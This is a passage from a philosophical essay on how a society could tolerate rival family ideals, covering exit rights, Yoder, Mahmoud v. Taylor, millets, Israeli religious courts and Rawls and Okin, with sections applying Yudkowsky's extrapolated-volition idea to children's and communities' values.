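The three partners have the opposite problem, because the law gives their relationship too little recognition to protect someone who leaves it. If one of them has raised a child for ten years without being a legal parent, she may lose the child by leaving. A policy of "no punishment" does not help her. A fair way out requires some legal recognition, though it can be narrow. Phillips mentions a 1989 British rule that let two widows of a polygamous marriage split a health service pension, although nobody domiciled in Britain could legally enter such a marriage.

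Even a woman with rights and money needs a place to live if she leaves. Fagan asks, "exit into what?" Zucker (2022), in *Between Intra-Group Vulnerability and Inter-Group Vulnerability*, argues that scholars have wrongly reduced the choice to state intervention or exit because they overlooked the state's part in making women vulnerable within their groups. For example, an immigration rule might tie a wife's residence permit to her marriage, and the state could change that rule without interfering with her family's beliefs.

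The three households could probably agree on a fairly specific list of protections for adults: no force, civil divorce, a share of property, contact with children, and a refuge for those who need it. The headship couple have their own reason to accept it, because they say a wife's submission should be willing, and it is hard to call it willing if she could not have left. The couple would reject the egalitarian upbringing Okin calls for, and so would some supporters of sharing who think the state should not inspect family life so closely.

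### The Amish and the Wisconsin school law

An eight-year-old cannot use any of these rights on her own. Norton would have the state step in for children, but intervention can go badly wrong. In 2008 Texas officials removed more than 400 children from the ranch of a polygamous Mormon sect after reports of abuse. The education scholar Sigal Ben-Porath notes that the officials acted against the stated wishes of some of the women there. The state's highest court soon ruled that officials had not justified taking all the children.

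The best-known American case on upbringing is *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), in which nobody alleged abuse. Wisconsin required children to attend school until age 16. Three Amish fathers, Jonas Yoder, Wallace Miller and Adin Yutzy, refused to send their children, aged 14 and 15, to school after eighth grade, and a court fined each father five dollars.

The fathers accepted basic schooling but objected to high school, which they thought taught Amish teenagers to value competition, worldly success and intellectual achievement at the age when they should be learning farm work and preparing for baptism. John Hostetler, a scholar of the Amish, testified that compulsory high school could eventually destroy their community.

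The Supreme Court ruled for the fathers. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that the Amish had shown, over three centuries, that their way of life was inseparable from their religion. The state could not override this just to gain one or two more years of schooling, especially as the Amish trained their teenagers well for the life they would lead. He added that few other groups could make such a strong case, and that rejecting modern society on purely philosophical grounds would not be enough.

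Wisconsin argued that some of these children might later leave. Burger answered that there was no evidence they would become burdens on society, since they would have practical skills and habits of hard work. This is a low standard, because a young woman who leaves the Amish and cleans houses for a living would meet it even if she had wanted to be a doctor.

Justice William Douglas dissented in part. He agreed with the ruling for Frieda Yoder's father, because Frieda, who was 15, had testified that her own religious beliefs were against high school. But nobody had asked the other two children, Vernon Yutzy and Barbara Miller, about their views. Douglas wrote that a child might want to be a pianist, an astronaut or an oceanographer, and that missing high school could permanently prevent it. He cited psychologists to show that a 14-year-old's moral judgement is close to an adult's, and he wanted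 the lower court to hear from Vernon and Barbara.

Burger replied that Wisconsin had prosecuted the parents, and that the case contained no evidence of a conflict between them and their children. He added that courts would intrude on families of every faith if they questioned children about their parents' religious decisions.

Douglas was right that the children had the most at stake, but a hearing might not have settled much. Frieda testified in a case against her own father, after fifteen years in one community, and had seen little of the life she was refusing. Her answer was sincere as far as anyone could tell, but it showed only what she wanted at that moment.

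### The right to an open future

Joel Feinberg's *The Child's Right to an Open Future* (1980) explains how parents can wrong a child who does not object. Some rights belong to adults, such as the right to choose a religion or a career. A child cannot use them yet, so others hold them in trust for her. Parents violate such a right if they close off an important choice before she is old enough to make it. Her agreement at eight is no defence, because the right protects the adult she will become.

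Feinberg wanted children to reach adulthood with as many opportunities as possible. On his view, an education that prepares a child for only one way of life wrongs her even if she turns out to like that life.

Richard Arneson and Ian Shapiro (1996) apply similar reasoning in *Democratic Autonomy and Religious Freedom*, a critique of *Yoder*. They argue that parents are trustees, and that a father's freedom to practise his religion does not include practising it through his daughter. A trustee must look after her interests, which include being able to judge ways of life critically and take part in democratic politics. Amish children become citizens whether or not their parents want them to. Arneson and Shapiro think the Court gave too much weight to the community's survival and too little to these interests.

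The philosopher Claudia Mills (2003) objects that nobody can keep every future open. A child who practises the violin for four hours a day closes off a future in gymnastics, and one who tries a little of everything may never be good at anything. Some futures also depend on an early start. A child who casually samples five religions has probably lost the chance to grow up inside one of them.

This objection weakens Feinberg's idea that children should have as many opportunities as possible. It is less of a problem for a modest version, which lets parents favour their own way of life but requires them to leave their children able to take up some others. Under that version, the headship couple could raise a daughter to admire her mother's life as long as she also learned enough to earn a living. Two more years of school might matter a great deal to her ability to earn a living, or very little,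 depending on what she could study later.

### The case for parents

The best defence of parental authority starts from the fact that somebody has to bring children up and nobody can do it neutrally, not from the idea that children are property. Halley remarks that parents always constrain their children by passing on a culture. The sharing couple do this too, because their children see their father wash up every evening and learn that this is what fathers do. If shaping a child's values were wrong in itself, the couple would be as guilty as the Amish.

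Children also seem to need adults who care about them more than about other children, and who hold definite values. *Gender, Choice and Partiality* calls the capacity to be partial to particular people a primary good, Rawls's term for something people need whatever their plans. Family life gives people room to use this capacity. The essay adds that a Rawlsian state could not take full charge of raising children, because moral development depends on some idea of a good life and the state is not supposed to choose one. It also argues that other arrangements would probably fail girls at least as often as families do.

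There is also a political reason to leave most decisions about upbringing to parents. If officials decided what values children should have, whoever won the next election could shape the next generation. The headship couple, the sharing couple and the three partners each have this reason, because any of them could be on the losing side.

These arguments support giving parents wide discretion, but they do not obviously support a veto over what children learn from anyone else. Amish parents would still have spent every evening with their children if the children had gone to high school. The philosopher William Galston, one of the strongest defenders of parents, thinks people must be able to live by their deepest commitments, and that for many this includes raising their children accordingly. But he also thinks people must have a meaningful chance to leave, which requires knowing about alternatives,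 being able to assess them, being free of brainwashing, and having the skills to live differently. Schools would have to provide at least some of these conditions.

### Storybooks in Maryland

The Amish wanted to keep their children out of school, while the parents in *Mahmoud v. Taylor* (2025) wanted theirs to attend but miss certain lessons.

In 2022 Montgomery County, Maryland, added storybooks with LGBTQ characters to its English lessons for young children. In *Uncle Bobby's Wedding*, a girl worries that her favourite uncle will have less time for her after he marries a man. At first, schools told parents when teachers would read the books and allowed children to leave the room. In 2023 the school board ended both practices, saying that the number of absences had become hard to manage and that letting children leave could stigmatise some pupils. Muslim, Catholic and Orthodox Christian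 parents sued.

The Supreme Court ruled for the parents by six votes to three at a preliminary stage. Justice Samuel Alito wrote that the books presented same-sex marriage as something to celebrate, and that the board had given teachers guidance on correcting children who disagreed. Relying on *Yoder*, he held that this threatened to undermine the beliefs the parents wanted to pass on. He said *Yoder* did not apply only to the Amish, and that the parents were not asking to control what the schools taught everyone else. The county had to warn parents and excuse their children while the case continued.

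Justice Sonia Sotomayor replied in dissent that it does not burden anyone's religion when children merely encounter ideas their parents reject. She wrote that public schools give children of all backgrounds practice at living in a diverse society, and that schools could not run if parents had to approve every story.

The county settled early in 2026, agreeing to give notice, excuse children and pay the parents $1.5 million. Other courts have extended the ruling. In December 2025 a federal judge in Massachusetts ordered schools in Lexington to excuse a kindergarten pupil from similar material while his father's case went ahead. The same month the Supreme Court told an appeals court to reconsider Amish schools' challenge to New York's vaccination rules in light of *Mahmoud*.

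In March 2026 the Court relied on *Mahmoud* again in *Mirabelli v. Bonta*. California's policies stopped schools from telling parents about a pupil's change of gender identity without the pupil's consent. The Court allowed an order in the parents' favour to take effect during the appeal. A child could want privacy when the parents wanted to know, so the case centred on the conflict between parent and child that Burger had not found in *Yoder*.

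Excusing children from lessons resembles a permissive rule for schools. The headship couple's son goes to the library, the sharing couple's daughter hears the story, and nobody has to agree about marriage. But this has a downside for the other children. Suppose the three partners' daughter watches several classmates leave because the teacher is about to read a book about a family like hers. The law still fully permits her household, but she has learned that some parents think a book about such a family is unfit for their children.

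A parent's right to excuse a child also differs from a child's right to leave. The boy in the library did not choose to go there, and the lesson he missed might have told him about lives he could later choose. It would matter even more if his sister missed a lesson on divorce law. According to Song, Rawls wanted every child to learn, for example, that leaving a religion is not a crime. *Mahmoud* does not decide whether parents could excuse a child from that.

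### Whose wishes to extrapolate for a child

Yudkowsky also calls parents and children a "dangerous" but accepted exception to his rule against acting on someone's extrapolated wishes when that person rejects them.

Infants are one of Yudkowsky's reasons for not starting from individual wishes alone. A six-month-old does not want to grow up, and he writes that "only genes and human parents" have the idea that infants are destined to become humans. If the AI extrapolated only the infant's present mind, it might produce a strange and powerful being with an infant's concerns. He thinks this would be taking a philosophy too far.

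He does not claim to know it would be wrong. People of the thirty-second century might say that such beings should go their own way. Or humanity might define a range of acceptable minds and require any mind outside that range to grow into it, so that a six-year-old would have to reach 18 before deciding what to become. He would leave the choice to humanity's extrapolated wishes, which can take account of what other people want for an infant. He imagines the Last Judge looking at the bereft parents, reading the philosophical justification and deciding whether to shut the AI down.

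So the direction of a child's growth has to come partly from other people. The requirement to reach 18 does not determine which people, because a daughter of the headship couple and a daughter of the sharing couple would both meet it, probably with different values.

Yudkowsky suggests that extrapolation might include growing up for another fifty years. A man of 40 would begin those years with a settled character, but a girl of four would still have nearly all her upbringing ahead of her, so the AI must assume something about where she grows up.

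Suppose she lives in a headship household. If she grows up there, she has an 80 per cent chance of favouring headship as an adult, and if she grew up in any other household she would have a 10 per cent chance. The AI could extrapolate her where she is and get 80 per cent. It could imagine her in another home and get 10. It could weight the homes by how common they are, with 40 per cent favouring headship as before:

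0.4 × 80 + 0.6 × 10 = 38 per cent

Each figure is a correct answer to a slightly different question about the same girl. About a quarter of the world's people are under 15, so the choice between these methods could determine whether a wish about the family coheres.

Asking which upbringing a child would later approve of does not help much. If 80 per cent of children from headship homes grow up to approve of headship, and 90 per cent of those from sharing homes grow up to approve of sharing, both upbringings pass this test.

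Yudkowsky's phrase "grown up farther together" suggests an answer, but a partisan one. Growing up together across households is more like attending a common school than being raised in a sheltered home. The headship parents could fairly complain that the procedure had already decided the question in *Yoder* against them.

His rule about spread, or unpredictability, may be more acceptable, because it has the AI leave options open and wait. The girl's view of headship is too unpredictable for the AI to count her as a supporter or an opponent, so it should make sure that she can decide later. This is close to Feinberg's open future, but it is based on uncertainty about what she will want, not on a right.

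Feinberg noticed the same circle, since the adult whose choices we are protecting is partly the product of the upbringing in question. He thought we could escape it by starting from the child. Even a small child has a temperament and some talents, and she helps to make herself as she grows. If a six-year-old girl takes clocks apart and argues with everyone, that is some evidence about her that doesn't depend entirely on her parents' ideal. Such evidence would narrow the range between 80 and 10 per cent but not remove it.

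### How much the households could agree on

The three households could agree on a minimum for every child. It would include safety from violence, the skills to earn a living, knowledge that adults may leave a marriage or a religion, and a growing say in decisions from about age 14. Galston and Feinberg could both accept most of this, although they start from opposing views. The Amish fathers accepted basic schooling and would have argued about the rest. Beyond this minimum, parents could teach that their own ideal of the family is best.

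They would probably not agree on what schools should teach about families, or on how much parents may keep from their children. Tolerating a neighbour's marriage means giving up control over someone else's life, but parents who accept the sharing couple's curriculum may feel that they are giving up their own children. The headship couple could therefore sincerely support freedom for all adults and still fight over a storybook used in school.

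These disputes also affect the agreement among adults, because the children will eventually decide whether to keep it. A camp that won control of the schools might not need to break the truce, since it could wait for the other side's children to grow up. Each camp therefore has a reason to bargain harder over upbringing than over anything else. More knowledge might not calm them, because it would show more exactly how much an upbringing changes what people come to want. Most likely, the camps would agree on a minimum for upbringing and keep a truce on everything beyond it, and households would have to renegotiate this arrangement as their children grew up.

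## Whether the agreed rule favours liberal views

Even if the households agreed on a minimum for everyone and kept to it, the headship couple could suspect that they had accepted somebody else's philosophy. It is hard to say whether they would be right until we define "permitting many kinds of family" more clearly, because a society can do it in two quite different ways.

### Free individuals or self-governing communities

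The philosopher Will Kymlicka (1996) describes two models of toleration in *Two Models of Pluralism and Tolerance*. Under the first, each person may practise a religion, try to convert others, change faith or give it up. Under the second, each community governs its own members and may punish those who dissent. Both models can keep the peace between communities, but only the first protects people who dissent from their own community.

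Suppose the headship wife joins another church and wants a divorce. Under the first model she applies to a civil court, and her old church has no say. Under the second, her old church's court hears the case and may refuse her. Nobody interferes with the sharing couple under either model, so they might not notice which one they lived under.

Kymlicka's main example of the second model is the millet system of the Ottoman Empire. From 1456 until the First World War, the empire's Muslim rulers recognised three non-Muslim communities, or millets: the Greek Orthodox, the Armenian Orthodox and the Jews. Each had its own religious head, courts and family law. The rulers also kept these communities in a lower position. Non-Muslims paid special taxes, wore distinctive dress, needed a licence to build a church and could not seek converts.

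Muslims could face punishment for heresy or for leaving their faith, and the Jewish and Christian communities restricted dissent too. Kymlicka calls the system "a federation of theocracies". The political theorist Michael Walzer adds that people had no rights of conscience against their own community, and that everyone had to belong to one.

That last condition would be a serious problem for the three partners. A millet could protect the headship couple from egalitarian neighbours, but the three partners would have no recognised community whose rules suited them. Kymlicka says the millet model works best for groups with a clear membership and leaders, and that diverse sexual lifestyles need another kind of toleration.

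The millets still have defenders. *Tolerance, Minorities, and Ideological Perspectives*, published by the Muslim research organisation Yaqeen Institute, describes group rights as arguably a more effective form of pluralism than individual liberty. The system did last nearly five centuries in a very mixed empire. But Moshe Halbertal (1996), replying to Kymlicka in *Autonomy, Toleration, and Group Rights*, points out that a dominant power granted self-rule to weaker groups. Rawls, by contrast, was looking for terms that different communities could shape together. The millets fit Forst's permission conception better than his respect conception.

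### Religious courts in Israel

Israel inherited a version of the Ottoman system. Rabbinical courts control marriage and divorce for Jews, Sharia courts for Muslims, and church courts for members of recognised churches. The state has no general civil marriage, but it registers marriages that couples enter into abroad.

An observant Jewish couple and an observant Muslim couple each live under the family law of their own tradition. A secular Jewish woman also lives under religious law, whether she wants to or not. If her husband refuses to give her a *get*, the document that ends a Jewish marriage, she remains married. The courts put pressure on people who refuse. Israel National News' *Israel's divorce rate plunges by 3.9% in 2025* reports 156 sanctions that year against 36 men who would not give a divorce and 41 against 12 women who would not accept one. The sanctions included closing bank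 accounts and revoking driving licences.

Israel's parliament, the Knesset, has recently extended the religious courts' powers twice. In November 2025 it passed a two-year measure that lets rabbinical courts decide child support as part of a divorce case. The campaign group Israel Hofsheet has challenged the measure in the Supreme Court, which has given the state until 3 January 2027 to defend it. According to the newspaper Globes, the group complains that the spouse who files first can force the other into a religious court, where women cannot serve as judges.

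The second law, from March 2026, lets rabbinical and Sharia courts arbitrate some civil disputes if everyone involved agrees in writing. It excludes disputes between spouses or former spouses. Israel National News' *Arbitration Law Approved* reports that Simcha Rothman, who chaired the committee that prepared the law, called it deeply liberal because it allows "two consenting adults" to settle a dispute by Torah law. Moshe Tur-Paz, a religiously observant member of the Knesset who opposed the law, warned that landlords, employers and even future spouses could pressure people into signing. Rothman told The Media Line that people always agree to things because of their culture and community, and that if this ruled out consent, "there is no such thing as consent in the world".

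As written, the arbitration law fits Kymlicka's first model, because it gives a community's court power only over people who choose it. The child support law gives the court power over a spouse who may not have chosen it, so that law fits the second model.

India also has separate family laws for different religions, but its ruling party is replacing them state by state with a uniform civil code. The code in the northern state of Uttarakhand took effect in January 2025. India's president approved codes for Gujarat and Assam in September 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *After Uttarakhand, Gujarat and Assam UCC Bills cleared by President Murmu*. Neither state has yet issued the rules that will bring its code into force.

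Gujarat's code gives sons and daughters equal property rights and bans polygamy. It also requires unmarried couples who live together to register with the authorities, and divorcing outside the courts can lead to three years in prison. When religious communities lose power, some of it may therefore go to the state rather than to individuals. The code is not fully uniform, since it exempts Gujarat's Scheduled Tribes, which are officially recognised indigenous groups, and leaves them to their own customs.

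People can therefore agree on toleration without agreeing on either model. In the earlier invented example, 70 per cent of people wanted to permit all three households, with a strength of 4. Suppose 40 of the 70 mean that individuals should be free, and the other 30 mean that communities should govern themselves. Each group opposes the other's version as strongly as it supports its own. On the invented formula, the individual version scores 160 − 240 = −80 and the community version scores 120 − 320 = −200. Neither coheres, even before counting the 20 per cent who opposed toleration altogether.

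### Neutral reasons with unequal effects

If they settled on the individual version, its supporters would probably call it neutral, but that word has two meanings. A rule has neutrality of justification when its justification does not depend on the claim that one way of life is better than another. It has neutrality of effect when it leaves every way of life equally easy to sustain.

The state can defend a right to divorce without ranking the three households, by saying that nobody should have to stay in a marriage against their will. But the right changes some households more than others. The sharing couple already think of their marriage as a continuing agreement between equals. The headship couple think of theirs as a lifelong order that neither of them made, but the law now treats it as something either can end.

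Even if the reasons for a rule are entirely neutral, its small effect on the next generation can become large over time. In the earlier example of birth rates, if a school rule cut the share of headship children who keep their parents' ideal from 80 to 60 per cent, the headship camp's share of society after three generations would be about half what it would otherwise have been.

Liberals usually promise only neutrality of justification. Kymlicka says openly that a liberal state must not rank ways of life, but lets those that cannot attract or keep enough members die out.

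### When a role becomes an option

The headship couple's deeper complaint is that the rule changes their way of life even if they keep every outward part of it. The philosopher Barbara Herman describes this kind of change in *Pluralism and the Community of Moral Judgment*, which is about how people with different values can reason together while respecting one another as persons. If a community believes that a woman's place is in the home, she writes, women may go on keeping house, but they may not be required to see it as their morally ordained place.

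Herman thinks the same process changes authority. She is unsure whether anyone, including fathers, may have the final word. If anyone may, the reasons must be ones that others can examine and reject, such as expertise or the need for a quick decision in an emergency.

A husband who believes in male headship could not then settle a question about the mortgage by saying that he is the husband. He could say that he understands mortgages. But if his wife trained as an accountant, that reason would favour her, and the couple would end up sharing leadership by expertise, as CBE International recommends.

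The law under an individual-choice rule demands much less than Herman does, because spouses never have to justify how they divide authority. It only lets the wife leave. Even so, the husband's authority lasts only as long as she consents to it. The Southern Baptists might not mind, since they want her submission to be willing. But submission can be willing without being optional. A soldier can willingly obey an order he has no right to refuse, and some traditionalists think of marriage in much the same way.

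The American political theorist Patrick Deneen makes this objection to liberalism as a whole in *Why Liberalism Failed* (2018). He argues that liberalism is presented as neutral about people's choices but teaches them to hedge their commitments and to regard every tie, including marriage, as open to revision. He thinks this changes them into people who find lifelong roles strange.

Deneen gives the example of the period when young Amish people may try life outside the community before deciding whether to join the church. Most join, and he recalls acquaintances who took this as a sign that the young people had not really been free. But if a choice counts as free only when family and tradition don't influence it, nobody can freely choose a traditional life. Rothman made a similar point about consent to religious courts.

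Deneen is persuasive about how habits of choice spread from one part of life to another, but less so about the cause. Higher wages for women and reliable contraception would have made headship more optional under many kinds of government. He could also say more about the people who were glad to escape the older arrangements, such as the wife who resented her role before the law changed and would not call the change a loss.

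### What liberals can say in reply

Rawls accepts in *Political Liberalism* that his principles are not neutral in effect, and argues that no regime's principles could be. He agrees with Isaiah Berlin, the British historian of ideas, that there is no social world without loss, because every set of basic institutions helps some ways of life to gain members and makes others harder to sustain. A society organised around headship would make the sharing couple's way of life harder to sustain.

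Neutrality of effect would also be a strange aim. To make every way of life equally easy to sustain, a state would have to give the most help to those that people were most eager to leave. It would also have to decide which ways of life deserved help, which would probably mean ranking them after all.

This reply shows that unequal effects are not enough to make a rule unfair, but it does not show that the headship couple's losses are fair. Rawls gives a further test. His view would be unjustly biased if unjust conditions under it allowed only individualistic ways of life to survive, or let them dominate so much that religious and communal ones could not flourish. The growth of the Amish and the ultra-Orthodox suggests that communal ways of life can do very well in liberal societies. But both groups have had help from the second model. The Amish won an exemption from high school, and the ultra-Orthodox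 live under religious courts, so nobody knows how they would have done under individual choice alone. A traditionalist could add that Rawls's test relies on a liberal view of which conditions are unjust.

In his later work Rawls tried to make liberalism easier for such people to accept. He thought it sectarian to base a constitution on the ideal of autonomy, so he asked people, for political purposes only, to regard one another as able to revise their aims. At home, the headship wife could still believe herself incapable of questioning her faith.

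Kymlicka doubts that the law can treat people as able to revise their beliefs without affecting private life. Once it does, they get rights to hear missionaries and leave their church, and they use those rights in private life. He cites the Hutterite property case, in which Justice Pigeon wrote in dissent that freedom of religion includes the freedom to abandon a religion, so a church may not make leaving almost impossible. A Hutterite who had accepted Rawls's view of citizens would find that argument hard to answer. Kymlicka also notices that none of the three groups in Rawls's example of an overlapping consensus rejects the idea that people can revise their beliefs in private life, so the example leaves out the hardest cases and makes agreement easier to reach.

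Galston offers traditionalists more. In *Two Concepts of Liberalism* (1995), he distinguishes a liberalism of autonomy, which he traces to the Enlightenment, from a liberalism of diversity, which he traces to the attempt to live with religious difference after the Reformation. He prefers the second, arguing that a state that promotes autonomy sides with reflection over tradition and puts pressure on groups that do not want to live reflectively. Halbertal agrees that a defence of freedom based on autonomy can impose one view of the good life on people who do not share it. He does not think kibbutz or Orthodox Jewish schools are intolerant when they teach children particular values but not autonomy.

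Galston's conditions for a meaningful chance to leave may bring autonomy back in, since people must know about other ways of life and be able to assess them. Still, his view requires only that the headship daughter be able to question her upbringing. Nobody has to teach her that questioning it is good. Her parents could more easily accept a school that told her other households exist than one that praised her for choosing among them.

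Kymlicka would ask why a diversity liberal should protect a heretic from his own community, since a federation of small theocracies already has plenty of diversity. Locke's argument against forcing faith gives one reason that does not depend on autonomy. The headship couple could accept the first model for that reason, which would make it partly their own rule.

Kymlicka would keep autonomy as the basis of liberalism but be slower to impose it. Before intervening in a community that rejects liberal principles, he would consider how severely it violates rights, how many of its members accept its rules, whether dissenters can leave, and what the state has promised it. Often the two sides would have to negotiate. A liberal who takes this approach admits to the headship couple that the liberal rule rests on a value they may reject. But their agreement would be closer to a treaty than to a shared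 principle.

### Marriage law

Even a state that mostly leaves people alone has to decide who counts as married or stop recognising marriage. Sherif Girgis, Ryan Anderson and Robert George defend a single definition in *What Is Marriage?* (2012). They hold that marriage unites a man and a woman in body as well as mind, is permanent and exclusive, and by its nature suits the bearing and raising of children. Infertile couples still qualify, in their view, because their union is of the same kind. They think the rival view reduces marriage to a very close emotional bond, and so cannot explain why marriage should last or why three people should not marry.

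The argument is philosophical and does not rely on scripture, but it lacks neutrality of justification because it depends on the claim that one kind of union has a special value. Its defenders would reply that people learn something about marriage from every definition of it, and that the law cannot avoid choosing one. The headship couple would welcome a rule based on this argument. The three partners would avoid prison under that rule, but would have no reason to think it fair.

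In *Minimizing Marriage* (2012), the philosopher Elizabeth Brake proposes letting adults exchange particular legal rights with anyone they have a caring relationship with, whatever their sex, and with several people at once. The grandmother could give her daughter the right to visit her in hospital and arrange her burial. The three partners could all give one another these rights, or give different rights to each. Brake argues that people need caring relationships whatever else they want from life, so the state can support these relationships without favouring romantic couples.

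Her reasons come closer to neutrality of justification, and the headship couple could marry under her law. But they would see the word "marriage" applied to an arrangement between friends, and they might feel that the law had adopted the view of marriage they reject. They may find the practical rights in her proposal, such as hospital visits, easier to accept. Girgis, Anderson and George object less to such rights if two sisters who share a home can have them as easily as two lovers. A law that granted these rights without calling the arrangement marriage might satisfy both sides on this fairly narrow point.

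The philosopher Clare Chambers would end state recognition of marriage. In *Against Marriage* (2017) she argues that recognising it endorses one way of life over others, and that this way of life has a long history of subordinating women. People could still hold weddings and call themselves married. The law would deal separately with matters such as owning a home together, raising a child or depending on someone's income, whether or not the people involved had held a wedding.

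| Proposal | What the headship couple get | What the three partners get | What they may object to |
|---|---|---|---|
| One definition (Girgis, Anderson and George) | Legal marriage on their own terms | No punishment, and perhaps some practical rights | The three partners have no status as a family |
| Wider recognition (Brake) | The same rights as everyone else | Rights over one another | The headship couple think the law misdescribes marriage |
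| No recognised marriage (Chambers) | Marriage as their church defines it, without legal status | Legal protection based on what they do | The headship couple's vow has no legal force |

Chambers's reasons are egalitarian, and the headship couple would reject most of them. But they could support her rule on the grounds that marriage belongs to God and the church, and that the state should not define it. A few conservative Christians have moved towards this view. In 2014 the religious magazine *First Things* published a pledge for ministers who no longer wished to sign government marriage certificates. In 2019 Alabama stopped issuing marriage licences, after some judges had refused to issue them to same-sex couples. Couples there now file a form, and the state records the marriage without requiring a ceremony. Alabama still recognises marriages, so this is only a small step towards Chambers's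 rule.

Of the three proposals, abolition is probably the easiest for a traditionalist to accept as a fair second-order rule, because no official definition would contradict what he teaches his children. He would still lose something. If the marriage ended, a court would divide the couple's property according to someone's idea of fairness and would not be bound by their vow. The Southern Baptist delegates of 2025 would refuse, given their view of what law is for. Traditionalists who expect their definition to win also have little reason to give up having an official definition.

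### Whether the method decides the result

Extrapolation might settle the choice between individuals and communities, and between these marriage laws, but the headship couple could object that the choice is already built into the method. Yudkowsky's proposal, as Arbital describes it, extrapolates the values of every living person and gives each person equal weight. If a procedure counts individuals and treats reconsidering one's values as an improvement, it would be no surprise if it recommended that individuals be free to reconsider theirs.

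The result can depend on whether the AI counts individuals or groups. Suppose 60 adults live in a city and all want individual choice in marriage. Another 40 live in four religious communities of ten. In each community, seven want the community to govern marriage and three want individual choice. If the AI counts people, individual choice wins by 72 to 28. If it counts the city and each community as one unit, community government wins by four to one.

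A commenter on Arbital's article lists other possibilities, such as giving weight to everyone who has ever lived or to future generations. The English writer G. K. Chesterton called tradition "the democracy of the dead", and a traditionalist might well prefer an electorate that included his ancestors. Arbital answers that the living are a simple group to agree on, and that they can still choose to give weight to the dead if they think it right. But this makes the ancestors' influence depend on their descendants' approval, which is roughly the order of authority a traditionalist disputes.

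The emphasis on reflection raises a similar problem. The headship wife may think it a virtue to remain faithful despite a clever argument she cannot answer. The procedure would treat her faithfulness as one more preference to examine. In *Whose Justice? Which Rationality?* (1988), the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre similarly complained that people in a liberal society may bring their ideas of the good into public debate only as preferences for others to weigh against their own. Leibo and colleagues also suspect that the search for values everyone's better self would endorse may end with one group imposing its values on others.

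Arbital has a partial defence. The article responds to the proposal that an AI should simply pursue liberal democratic values by arguing that these values are good but incomplete, and that calling every move towards them progress assumes we already know where progress leads. It imagines ancient Greeks who would have built an AI to pursue glorious death in battle, and asks how they could have avoided making their mistakes permanent. The article applies the same caution to people today, so liberal values would have to survive extrapolation like any others.

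The best reply is that counting individuals doesn't commit the method to a liberal conclusion. An individual can want to live under a community's authority, and if enough people clearly wanted that after reflection, extrapolation could recommend something like the millets. The Muslim programmers in Yudkowsky's story expected the same procedure to lead everyone to Islam. They may have been wrong, but the rules allowed that outcome.

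Counting communities would be more partisan in another way. Somebody would have to decide who speaks for each community, and in many that would be the male elders. The result would leave out the 12 dissenters in the example. A wife can still ask the method to follow her husband's judgement if it counts her separately, but she cannot ask for anything else if it counts her only through him.

This reply answers the charge that a liberal result is guaranteed, but it does not make the method neutral in effect. Individuals count by default, so people who want communities to count must persuade very many individuals, while their opponents do not have to persuade any communities. Requiring people to reflect may also suit the sharing couple's ideals better than the headship couple's, even when neither couple changes its mind.

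If it ever became possible to extrapolate anyone's values, the builders could try different versions of the method. They could include the dead, give communities some weight, or give people more knowledge without making them more willing to revise deep commitments. If most of these versions still permitted the three households, the headship couple would have much less reason to blame the method. If the permissive rule appeared only in the version that counted living individuals and encouraged them to reconsider everything, the couple's complaint would be largely correct.

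## Whether the rule would leave inequality between men and women in place

The headship couple fear that a permissive rule would slowly change their marriage. Many feminists fear the opposite, that it would protect marriages in which the husband controls the money and makes the decisions. People who agree not to interfere in their neighbours' homes are also agreeing to tolerate a good deal of inequality inside them.

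### What Rawls asks of families

Rawls (1997), in *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited*, compares the family to a church. A liberal state lets the Catholic Church choose its bishops without elections, but it doesn't treat heresy as a crime, and anyone may leave the faith. So principles of justice limit what a church can do to its members but don't determine how it is run. Rawls thinks they limit families in the same way. Parents need not raise their children by the principles that govern a constitution, but a wife has all the rights of a citizen, including at home. He denies that any private sphere is exempt from justice.

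He accepts that a liberal society may have to allow some traditional division of labour between husbands and wives, for example among religious couples, provided it is fully voluntary and neither results from injustice nor leads to it. The state may not order couples to share the housework equally or penalise those who don't, because that would interfere with basic liberties such as freedom of religion. It should try to eliminate the involuntary division of labour and accept whatever remains.

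A lot therefore depends on what "voluntary" means. In a footnote, Rawls distinguishes between doing what is rational in unfair circumstances and doing what is rational in fair ones, and says he means the second. Suppose two wives stay at home with their children. One does so because of her faith. The other does so because employers would pay her a fifth less than her husband for similar work, so the family would lose more money if he stayed at home. Rawls would accept the first arrangement and treat the second as a sign of injustice elsewhere. But neighbours would see no difference between the two homes, and many wives might have both reasons.

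Rawls also says that women have long done an unjust share of the work of raising children, and that society should either equalise their share or compensate them for it. He mentions a common proposal to give a wife who raises the children an equal claim to the income her husband earns during the marriage and, if they divorce, an equal share of the increase in the family's assets. The headship couple could probably accept this, although the husband would have less control over the money.

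### Okin's criticism

Rawls wrote these pages partly in reply to Susan Moller Okin, whose *Justice, Gender, and the Family* (1989) had criticised his earlier work. Rawls relied on families to give children their first sense of justice, and Okin asked how children could learn to treat others as equals in a home where one parent commands and the other serves. Rawls partly agreed. He cited Mill's complaint that the family of his day was a school for male despotism, and wrote that if this was true, a democracy could use its principles of justice to reform the family. He did not explain how to tell whether a particular kind of family taught male despotism.

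According to *Gender, Choice and Partiality*, Okin also argued that families are political in their own right, because questions of power, resources and conflicting interests matter at least as much inside them as outside. She thought Rawls should regard sects that teach wives to submit as unreasonable by his own standards. If tolerating such groups conflicted with women's equality, she would choose equality. The essay defends Rawls, but accepts that his supporters cannot answer Okin just by saying that the principles of justice do not apply directly to family life, because she was asking whether a just society should keep an institution that works this way.

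### A cycle between home and work

Okin described a cycle in which women's disadvantages at home and at work reinforce each other. A wife who does more at home has less time for paid work, so she earns less. The couple then lose less money if she cuts her hours further than if he cuts his. She would also be worse off than her husband if they separated, which makes it harder for her to insist on a different arrangement.

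The Korea Times' *Fathers take on more, but mothers still bear heavier domestic workload* (2026) reports on South Korean couples aged 25 to 39 with children in which both partners have jobs. In 2024 the women spent four hours a day on housework and care, and the men two hours and 17 minutes. The men did an hour more of paid work, but the women still worked 43 minutes longer in total. According to Segye Ilbo's *같이 벌어도 집안일은 여전히 ‘엄마 몫’*, the gap at home was 34 minutes among working couples without children, compared with an hour and 43 minutes among those with children. These are different couples, so the figures don't prove that becoming parents caused all of the difference.

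Suppose a couple, Jisoo and Minho, work these average paid hours and both start on 10 an hour. Suppose also that employers promote people faster if they work longer hours, so Minho's hourly pay rises by 3 per cent a year and Jisoo's by 1.5 per cent.

| | Minho | Jisoo |
|---|---|---|
| Paid work per day | 5 h 20 min | 4 h 20 min |
| Daily pay at the start | 53 | 43 |
| Hourly pay after ten years | 13.4 | 11.6 |
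| Daily pay after ten years | 72 | 50 |

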